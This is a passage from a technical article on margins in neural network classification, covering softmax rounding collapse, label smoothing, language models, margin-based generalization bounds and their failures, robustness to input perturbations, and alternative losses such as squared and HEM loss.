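| 10^−8 | 18.4 | 17.9 | 13.0 |
| 10^−12 | 27.6 | 27.4 | 15.1 |
| 10^−16 | 36.8 | 36.8 | 12.7 |

Both columns of measurements are for 32-bit arithmetic. The corrected formula avoids softmax collapse, and its margins match the prediction closely. With the standard formula, the predicted level is above the 32-bit limit of 16.6, so collapse disrupts training before the margin reaches it. Without weight decay, the margins kept rising past log(1/ε). These are raw margins, so they don't show how close the normalised margin came to its maximum.

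Label smoothing, which mixes the one-hot label with equal probabilities for all classes, also sets a finite target for the margin. With ten classes and 10% smoothing, the target probabilities are 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is the predicted probabilities minus these targets, so it reaches zero when the correct class's score exceeds each of the others by log 91, or about 4.5. A larger margin raises the loss, whose minimum is 0.50.

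Noisy labels stop the margin theorems from applying only if training doesn't fit them. A large network can memorise wrong labels, as the small Inception model did, and the theorems then apply to those labels too. But if two identical inputs have different labels, no network can classify both correctly, so the smallest margin can never be positive and the total loss never falls below log 2. The same is true of any run that stops while some noisy examples are still misclassified.

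### Language models

Developers usually pretrain language models for about one pass over a very large body of text, where the next word is often uncertain. If "tea" follows some phrase 60% of the time and "coffee" the other 40%, the expected cross-entropy is lowest, at 0.673, when the score for "tea" is 0.405 above the score for "coffee". The margin is then −0.405 whenever the next word is "coffee". A larger gap would make the predicted probabilities less accurate.

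Long passages rarely repeat word for word, so a large enough model could in principle memorise what comes next in each one, but this would take many passes through the data. In a single pass, the model trains on each passage about once, so training never reaches the late phase in which the same few examples with the smallest margins dominate the gradient. For the total loss on a text of ten billion tokens to fall below the log 2 threshold, the average loss would have to be below 7 × 10^−11 per token.

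The theorems come closer to describing fine-tuning for many epochs on a small dataset with one right answer per example, because such training can drive the loss towards zero. They still don't cover a standard transformer, because it uses softmax attention and normalisation layers.

Rounding can affect a language model even when it is uncertain about most tokens, because some are easy to predict. If software computes the softmax in bfloat16, any probability above about 99.6% rounds to 1. Liu and colleagues, whose experiments included a 110-million-parameter language model, report that in more realistic tasks, rounding on only some examples can make parameter norms grow quickly without a visible jump in the loss.

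## Margins, test error and robustness

The growth of the normalised margin might explain why overparameterised networks do well on new data. This explanation requires that training finds a large normalised margin, that a large normalised margin bounds the test error, and that the bound is tight enough to account for the observed test errors. The theorems on homogeneous networks only partly support the first requirement, since gradient flow can end at a KKT point with half the largest margin. Proven bounds on the test error exist, but they are usually far too loose to explain the observed errors.

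### A margin bound for networks

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved one of the best-known margin bounds. With high probability over the choice of N training examples, every network and every threshold γ above zero satisfy

test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + BR/(γ√N)

up to constants, logarithmic factors and a small term for the confidence level. Here B is the typical length of an input. R is the network's spectral complexity,

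R = (s_1 × … × s_L) × (the sum over layers of (b_i/s_i)^(2/3))^(3/2)

where s_i is the spectral norm of layer i's weight matrix and b_i is the sum of the lengths of its neurons' weight vectors.

Raising γ shrinks the second term of the bound but increases the share of examples that fall short of the threshold. Quadrupling N halves that term if nothing else changes. The product of the s_i limits how much the outputs can change per unit of change in the input. The ratio b_i/s_i is larger when a layer's neurons respond to many different directions. For a layer of 100 neurons with weight vectors of length 1, the ratio is 100 if the vectors are perpendicular and 10 if they are identical.

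The proof counts how many networks of a given complexity differ noticeably on the training inputs. With a larger γ, two networks can differ more in their scores and still count as the same, so there are fewer distinct networks to count and less room to overfit.

Dividing γ by R cancels the effect of scaling up the weights. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) calls this division critical to a valid bound.

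However, Lyu and Li's theorem uses the Euclidean norm rather than R. The spectral norm of a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 neurons can be anywhere from equal to its Euclidean norm to 32 times smaller. A rise in the Euclidean normalised margin therefore doesn't guarantee a rise in γ/R.

Bartlett and colleagues tested the measure on AlexNet, an image network, trained on CIFAR-10 with either correct or random labels. The raw margins looked similar, but the margins divided by R were clearly smaller for random labels. These normalised margins also levelled off during training, although the weights kept growing. The measure can therefore be used to distinguish a network that learned something from one that memorised noise, which is much easier than ranking networks trained on the same correct labels.

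### Bounds that grow with more data

A useful bound should fall as the training set grows, because the test error does. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found bounds that grew instead. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, one image at a time, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell as N^(−0.43), where N is the number of training images, while the bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a similar one grew at least as fast as N^0.68. With 16 times as much data, the error would fall to 30% of its previous value and the bounds would grow more than sixfold. The bounds grew mainly because the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to N. The problem was less severe with larger batches.

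Nagarajan and Kolter blame uniform convergence, the technique behind most such bounds. It bounds the gap between training and test error for every classifier in a set at once. They use a linear example to show how it fails. Each input has a few features that indicate the label and D features that are pure noise. Training adds up the inputs, each multiplied by its label, so the weights contain the useful signal plus the noise from every training example.

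In their construction, the signal adds 4 to every margin. On a training example, its own noise adds about 32 more. On a new example, the noise adds a random amount centred on zero, with a standard deviation of about 1 if there are 1,000 noise features per training example. The classifier is therefore right on almost every new example.

Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example gives a dataset that is just as likely as the original, but its margins are about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every example wrong. A uniform bound has to cover this classifier on this dataset too, so it must allow for a gap of nearly 100% between training and test error, even though the actual gap is close to zero. This holds even if the bound covers only the accurate classifiers that training produces.

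The theorem applies to two-sided bounds, which limit how far the test error can be above or below the training error. It doesn't rule out uniform convergence for training with weight decay.

### Near-maximum margins

*Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (Glasgow, Wei and colleagues, 2022) extended the objection to one-sided bounds and classical margin bounds, assuming that a bound must work for a whole family of data distributions. But it also proved that in the same kind of setting, any classifier whose margin is close enough to the maximum has almost no test error if the signal is strong enough relative to the noise.

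A simplified version of their linear setting shows how both can be true. Each input has one feature equal to its label and many noise features. Suppose the noise vectors of the N training examples are perpendicular to one another and have length √N. The table compares three classifiers with weight vectors of length 1.

| Classifier | Smallest training margin | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the signal | 1 | 0% |
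| Uses only the training noise | 1 | 50% |
| Maximum margin, an equal mix of both | 1.414 | Almost 0% |

The last figure assumes at least 100 times as many noise features as examples, so that new noise barely affects the output. The first two classifiers have the same margin, so no bound based on the margin alone can distinguish between them. But noise alone can't produce a margin above 1, so any classifier with a larger margin must use the signal. The maximum-margin classifier still generalises even though it memorises the noise.

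Classical bounds can't reproduce this jump, because they improve smoothly as the margin grows. Glasgow and colleagues prove similar results for a two-layer network with a trained first layer. But their guarantee requires a margin within a small fraction of the maximum, and a classifier with half the maximum margin can fail badly. Theorems that show only convergence to a KKT point don't ensure a margin that close to the maximum.

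### A case with a proved link

For linear classifiers, gradient descent does approach the maximum margin, so a guarantee for the maximum-margin classifier is also a guarantee for training. Cao, Gu and Belkin (2021), in *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures*, prove one for two overlapping clouds of points centred at μ and −μ. If each of the d features has noise of variance 1 and d is at least of order N², the test error is at most

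exp(−C N‖μ‖⁴ / (N‖μ‖² + d))

for some constant C. Their lower bounds match this up to constants when either term of the denominator dominates.

Suppose N = 100, d = 10,000 and, for illustration, C = 1. If the centres are at distance 10 from the origin, the exponent is −50 and the error is negligible. At distance 3, the exponent is −0.74, so the bound allows an error of up to 48%. Both training sets are separable and both classifiers have the largest possible margin, but whether they predict well depends on the strength of the signal.

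The proof also connects cross-entropy to squared loss. In such high dimensions, every training example is a support vector, so the maximum-margin classifier outputs exactly +1 or −1 on each one. This makes it the shortest weight vector that fits the labels exactly, which is also the vector that gradient descent on squared loss finds when started from zero. Here the two losses lead to identical predictions, even though only cross-entropy makes the margins grow without bound.

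### Margins across many trained networks

Margins could still predict test error even if the bounds are loose. In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) estimated each training example's distance to the decision boundary at the input and three hidden layers of a network. They summarised the distances by their quartiles and similar statistics, and fitted a linear formula to predict the gap between training and test accuracy. The formula predicted the gap well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but distances from one layer alone were not enough.

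*Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) points out that the main score pools networks that differ in several ways at once, and gives little evidence about what happens when only one thing changes. The formula also has coefficients fitted to other trained networks, so its success doesn't show that a larger margin by itself means a smaller generalization gap. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) takes a simpler approach and averages a constrained distance in input space over up to 5,000 training examples.

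*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019), a larger study, found much less support for the output margin. It trained 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, varying seven settings such as depth, width and learning rate. Training stopped at a cross-entropy of about 0.01 for each network, so that differences in training loss would not affect the results. Kendall's τ measures how well a quantity ranks the networks by their generalisation gap, from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one. The last column converts τ into the share of network pairs ranked correctly, ignoring ties.

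| Measure | Kendall's τ | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.537 | 23% |
| Output margin | 0.124 | 56% |
| Remaining differences in cross-entropy | 0.149 | 57% |
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of the weights | 0.484 | 74% |

Sharpness measures how easily small changes to the weights cause training errors. The output margin here is the raw margin that 10% of the training images fall below. It ranked networks of different depths well (τ = 0.758). Dropout switches off random neurons during training, and when only the dropout rate changed, larger margins went with larger gaps (τ = −0.593). The spectral-norm bound, which resembles that of Bartlett and colleagues, ranked most pairs in the wrong order.

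A correlation between margins and test performance can't show whether the margin itself affects performance. *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021), for example, found that the area under the curve of sorted normalised margins predicted test performance across 100 convolutional networks. But the networks differed in the size of their starting weights, which could have affected both the margins and test performance.

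Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, set the margin directly by fixing the size of each layer's weights and training with a squared loss whose target was the desired margin. On 1,000 MNIST images, they gave a network trained on random labels larger spectrally normalised margins than one trained on the correct labels. The first network's test accuracy was still 10%, against 81% for the second. In a standard training setup, however, test error closely followed the normalised margin when they changed it. The margin can therefore affect test error, but it doesn't determine it alone.

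In some recent theoretical results, further training towards a maximum margin also makes predictions worse. Braun and colleagues studied linear classifiers on matrices with some wrong training labels. They proved that a single step of spectral descent can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and still do well on new data. Continued training can then lead to a direction with much higher test error.

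### Robustness and distance in input space

In Lyu and Li's experiment on MNIST, longer training increased the normalised margin 21-fold, while test accuracy fell slightly, from 99.3% to 99.1%. The network did become more robust, meaning that it took a larger change to an image to make the network misclassify it. Lyu and Li searched for such changes with a standard attack at five points in training.

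The network became more robust on both training and test images up to epoch 935. The final network, after 10,000 epochs, was only slightly more robust than that one but clearly more robust than the first. On test images, the gains appeared only for changes longer than about 0.2 (pixel values range from 0 to 1). These measurements can overstate robustness because an attack may miss the smallest change that causes an error. Lyu and Li got similar curves with different attack settings.

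The maximum margin in parameter space can nevertheless leave the boundary very close to the data. Take a two-layer ReLU network without biases, and 10,000 perpendicular inputs of length 1, half from each class. A neuron that responds to all 5,000 positive inputs needs far less weight than 5,000 separate neurons. The largest normalised margin therefore comes from one such neuron for each class, and the output is

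ReLU(u·x) − ReLU(v·x)

where u is the sum of the positive inputs and v is the sum of the negative ones.

Every training example has a margin of 1. But the vector v − u has length 100, and moving a positive input along it by a distance of only 0.01 brings the output to zero. The same change works for all 5,000 positive inputs, because it slightly reduces the network's response to each positive example and slightly increases its response to each negative one. With 10,000 features, a random change ten times as long typically moves the output by less than 0.1, so tests with ordinary noise would rarely reveal the problem.

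A network with one neuron per example and a bias of −0.5 on each is much more robust, because its classification of every input stays the same under any change shorter than 0.5. It needs much larger weights, so a preference for small weights disfavours it.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved in 2022 that this can happen in training. When inputs are nearly perpendicular, gradient flow on two-layer ReLU networks leads to solutions that small changes to the input can fool, even though robust networks exist. Frei, Vardi and colleagues proved in 2023 that for data in well-separated clusters, the same bias of gradient flow produces networks that predict new examples well but are easy to fool.

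These proofs are consistent with Lyu and Li's measurements. Lyu and Li compared a network with earlier versions of itself, while the proofs are about how far the network at the end of training falls short of the most robust network possible. In the example above, suppose one positive input initially has a margin of 0.5 and the rest have a margin of 1. That input is about 0.005 from the boundary. If training equalises the margins, its distance doubles to 0.01, which is still a fiftieth of the distance in the robust network.

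### Accuracy with other losses

High accuracy does not seem to require a loss that, like cross-entropy, keeps falling as the margin grows. Squared loss stops favouring larger margins at a finite value, and it performs comparably. *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes large-scale experiments by Hui and Belkin in which squared loss tended to do better than cross-entropy on language tasks, while cross-entropy was usually slightly more accurate on images.

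Hu and colleagues also analyse theoretically two-layer networks so wide that training behaves almost like fitting a linear model on fixed features. If a gap separates the two classes, a network trained with squared loss makes no errors on new data, with a probability that approaches 1 as the training set and the width grow. Its decision boundary also stays at least some fixed distance from the data. In their experiments, networks trained with squared loss had similar test error to those trained with cross-entropy, but were more robust and gave more reliable probabilities.

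Carefully designed explicit margin losses also come close. In *A margin-based replacement for cross-entropy loss*, Spratling and Schütt (2025) start from a hinge loss that penalises each incorrect class unless the correct class outscores it by a fixed margin μ. Averaging these penalties over all classes works badly, perhaps because the average becomes tiny while some examples are still misclassified. Their high error margin (HEM) loss averages only the penalties that are at least as large as the mean. They set μ to √(2000/N), where N is the number of training examples, which gives 0.2 for CIFAR-10.

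| Task | HEM compared with cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Classifying ordinary test images | About 1 percentage point less accurate on average |
| Recognising that an image belongs to no known class | Better in 14 of 15 comparisons |
| Learning a series of tasks without forgetting | Considerably better in 11 of 16 comparisons |
| Labelling every pixel of an image | Better in all 8 comparisons on the two larger datasets, mixed on the smallest |

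The first two rows cover five image collections, from MNIST to ImageNet, with three networks each. The last row uses a version of HEM with larger margins for rare classes. Spratling and Schütt took most of the training settings from work that used cross-entropy, which probably put HEM at a disadvantage. HEM also did better against deliberate attacks, but only on a measure that gives credit for rejecting an image the network would have misclassified. Accuracy on the attacked images was low for every loss.

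These results suggest that a classifier can be about as accurate without margins that grow forever, but the networks may still have had large normalised margins. A loss that stops at a raw margin of 0.2 can produce a large normalised margin if the weights are small, and the CIFAR networks were trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights. For a homogeneous network, finding the smallest weights that give every example a margin of 0.2 is the maximum-margin problem with a different constant. Spratling and Schütt compared accuracy and confidence, not normalised margins, so HEM's success doesn't show how large a normalised margin good accuracy requires.
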